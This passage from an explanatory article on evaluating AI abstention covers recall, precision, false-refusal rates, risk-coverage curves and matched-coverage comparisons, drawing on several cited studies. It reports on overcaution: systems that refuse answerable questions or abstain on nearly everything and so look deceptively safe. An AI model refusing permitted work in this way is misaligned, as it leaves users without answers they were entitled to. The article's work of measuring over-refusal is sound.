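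Only one refusal withheld a correct result. This is partly because the assistant automatically refuses if its query fails to run. Asking for confirmation was more burdensome, since about 41% of the queries it asked about were already right. Any test can collect this information by recording the system's route and then making the system give its best answer.

### A system that always picks something

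The opposite constant policy commits every time. In *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, Lee (2026) tested an assistant that runs on a device without a server and has 70 local actions. Of 600 requests in Korean and English, 150 needed something the device couldn't do and should have gone to a server. A simple text search, which returns the closest local action, chose one for 134 of those 150 requests. Adding a separate component that first decided whether any local action was suitable reduced this to 12.

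The fix also reduced the number of requests for which the system wrongly chose an action that would change data, from 269 to 43 out of 600. Overall accuracy rose from 37% to 59%. Sending every request to the server would have scored 25%. Corrected for that baseline, the scores are about 16% and 46%.

Lee also guards against a system that raises its score by sending every task to the server. One of the measures gives credit for sending a task there even if the device could have done it, so Lee also reports the share of requests that stay on the device. The tuning procedure allows harmful mistakes on at most 9 of the 150 requests and questions to the user on at most 120 of the 600. Within those limits, it keeps as many requests on the device as possible.

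The final version kept 376 of a possible 450 requests on the device and made nine harmful mistakes. Without the count of requests handled on the device, a system that never acted would look perfectly safe, like the variant in *Route Before Response* with no false dispatches. The numbers may differ in practice, because Lee wrote the requests and a simulated user confirmed the proposed actions with perfect accuracy.

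### Why abstention recall needs precision

Abstention recall is the share of items requiring abstention on which the system abstained. It is the main measure in AbstentionBench, the test that includes the drug-dose question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These fall into six groups:

- questions whose answer nobody knows
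- questions that assume something false
- questions about events after the model's training
- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions with missing context
- questions whose intended meaning is unclear

The datasets also include answerable questions. For three of the datasets, the researchers created unanswerable versions of maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. They counted any reply that avoided a direct answer, including a clarifying question, as an abstention. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labeled.

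Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions, although it made answers to the answerable questions more accurate. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason improved its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or worse.

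A prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model with little loss of precision. The decline is therefore partly due to a lack of instructions about abstaining, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying weakness.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% figure shouldn't be applied to current ones. The measurement is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers checked the automatic judge on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. *DMAIC-Bench* found that more recent agents still have trouble stopping, but it didn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

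High recall alone proves little, because always abstaining gives a recall of 100%. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, exposes this. S abstained 22 times and was right 16 times:

| Policy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 80% | 73% | 0.76 |
| Always abstain | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Kirichenko and colleagues measured all three but concentrated on recall because precision was generally high. That was sensible for the models they tested, but it would be risky for a model trained specifically to abstain. In the search experiment, HALT abstained on 99% of the MuSiQue twins, but only about 51% of its abstentions on that set were on twins, close to the 50% that choosing at random would give.

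Precision depends on the mix of items, so it needs a baseline as well. If 90% of a test is unanswerable, a system that always abstains has 90% precision and an F1 of 0.95. In the study of undocumented databases, Helwig counted an abstention as correct if a language model used directly couldn't describe the column adequately. By this standard, 88.8% of the abstentions were correct, but abstaining at random would have scored 73.1%. The system was selective, but it beat random abstention by only 15.7 percentage points.

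The false-refusal rate is often easier to interpret because it covers only items that the system should have answered. S refused 6 of 60 such items, or 10%, and adding more unanswerable items to the test wouldn't change that rate.

All these measures require a label for each response. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench*, a web page of results for 23 models, gives only summary scores and identifies the models by codes, so readers can't build a confusion matrix from it.

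### Risk-coverage curves

Coverage and selective accuracy describe a system at one level of caution. If the system also gives a confidence score for each answer, an evaluator can show how it would perform at every level. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, keeps the top 10%, 20% and so on, and records the error rate among those kept. Plotting these error rates against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

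Suppose a system answers ten questions and, in order of confidence, gets them right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. The curve includes these points:

| Coverage | Answers kept | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the error rates as an average. For the ten answers it is 0.19. Putting all six right answers first would give 0.11, and a random order would give 0.40 on average. A normalized version is

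$$
\frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}},
$$

which is 0 for the best possible order and 1 for a random one. Here it is about 0.26. A constant policy has no useful order, so it can't do well on this measure by staying silent.

The normalized area measures only how well a system ranks its own answers. A system that gets one question in 20 right can have a perfect score if it ranks that answer first. Any report of the score therefore has to include the full curve, or at least the accuracy at several levels of coverage.

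### Comparing systems at the same coverage

Selective accuracy usually rises when a system answers fewer questions, so comparing it between systems with different coverage favors the one that answers less. In Helwig's results on Spider with all the names removed, for example, the database assistant answered 25% of the questions with 75% accuracy, while the language model used directly answered all of them with 42% accuracy.

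Helwig then gave the language model a cheap way to abstain. It answered each question five times, and the share of matching results served as its confidence. When the two systems answered the same share of the questions, the assistant's advantage almost vanished:

| Coverage | Database assistant | Language model with five samples |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69% | 67% |
| 50% | 44% | 56% |

The assistant was much better than the language model at ranking its answers, with a normalized area of 0.11 against 0.47. But only 22% of the assistant's queries were right to begin with, compared with 39% of the language model's. Someone who wanted half of the questions answered would have been better off with the language model, the simpler method.

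A verifier study leaves this comparison open. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested programs that judge whether a maths answer is correct. A router picked a verifier according to the form of the answer, such as a fraction or an interval. It was right on 97.1% of the cases it judged, but it judged only 55.6% of the 5,556 cases:

| Verifier | Coverage | Accuracy on cases judged |
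|---|---|---|
| Loose text match | 100% | 89.5% |
| Router | 55.6% | 97.1% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 42.6% | 94.9% |
| Numeric match | 30.9% | 98.2% |

The loose text match made about 583 errors in total. Depending on how many of them fell among the cases that the router judged, the loose match's accuracy on those cases could be anywhere from 81% to 100%. The totals therefore can't show which method was better on the cases they both judged. Xin doesn't claim that the router is better overall, and notes that the same labels were used to choose the verifier for each form and to score the result, so a fair estimate needs new cases.

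The totals let us compare the two methods under a stated penalty for wrong verdicts. The loose match gave about 4,973 correct verdicts and 583 wrong ones, while the router gave about 2,998 and 90. If a correct verdict earns one point and a missing verdict earns zero, the router scores higher only when a wrong verdict loses more than about four points.

An evaluator can match coverage by scoring both systems on the same items, which compares the quality of their answers. Or the evaluator can score each system on the 50% of items where it is most confident, which also tests how well it picks out the items it gets right. Either is better than comparing S's selective accuracy of 80% with G's 58%. On the 64 items that S answered, G may have got from 42 to 54 right (66% to 84%), so S's answers to those items might be no better than G's.

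### A minimal report

A report on any route score should first describe the test. In the original 100-item test, 80 items allow one route and 20 allow two. A system that always abstains scores 20, one that always verifies scores 20 if a lookup ends the item, and one that always asks or hands off scores zero. On the route-only score, a system that always answers gets 80.

The results for each system can then fit in one table. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

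| Measure | System G | System S |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers / wrong answers | 58 / 42 | 51 / 13 |
| Abstentions / lookups | 0 / 0 | 22 / 14 |
| Coverage | 100% | 64% |
| Selective accuracy | 58% (48-67%) | 80% (68-88%) |
| Strict accuracy | 58% (48-67%) | 51% (41-61%) |
| False refusals on answer-only items | 0 of 60 (0-6%) | 6 of 60 (5-20%) |
| Abstention recall | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 (58-92%) |
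| Abstention precision | n/a | 16 of 22 |
| Route-only score | 80% | 90% |
| Allowed-route correctness | 58% (48-67%) | 81% (72-87%) |
| Corrected for the best non-answering policy | 48% | 76% |

The confusion matrix goes below this table. S's matrix appears above. G's has 48 right and 12 wrong answers in the first row, 20 wrong answers in the second, and 10 right and 10 wrong answers in the third. If the systems report their confidence, the author should add risk-coverage curves.

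The intervals above treat the items as independent, which is often wrong. The database assistant's 640 answers on Spider came from only 11 databases, and many questions recurred under different conditions. Treating the answers as independent gives its 86% accuracy an interval of 83% to 89%. Helwig resampled whole databases instead and got 78% to 93%.

A small test may also miss a real difference. Hu and colleagues estimate that their procedure, with 1,319 problems and hundreds of simultaneous comparisons, would detect a true three-point gain only 44% of the time. Finding no significant gain therefore doesn't show that the systems are equally good.

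Comparing two systems requires their results on each item, because the uncertainty in the difference depends on how often both succeed on the same item. S leads G by 23 points on allowed-route correctness. The 95% interval for that lead is about 14 to 32 points if their successes overlap as much as possible, and 9 to 37 if they overlap as little as possible. G leads S by seven points on strict accuracy, with an interval of 2 to 12 points with the most overlap and -5 to 19 with the least, so readers need the item-level results to know whether G is ahead.
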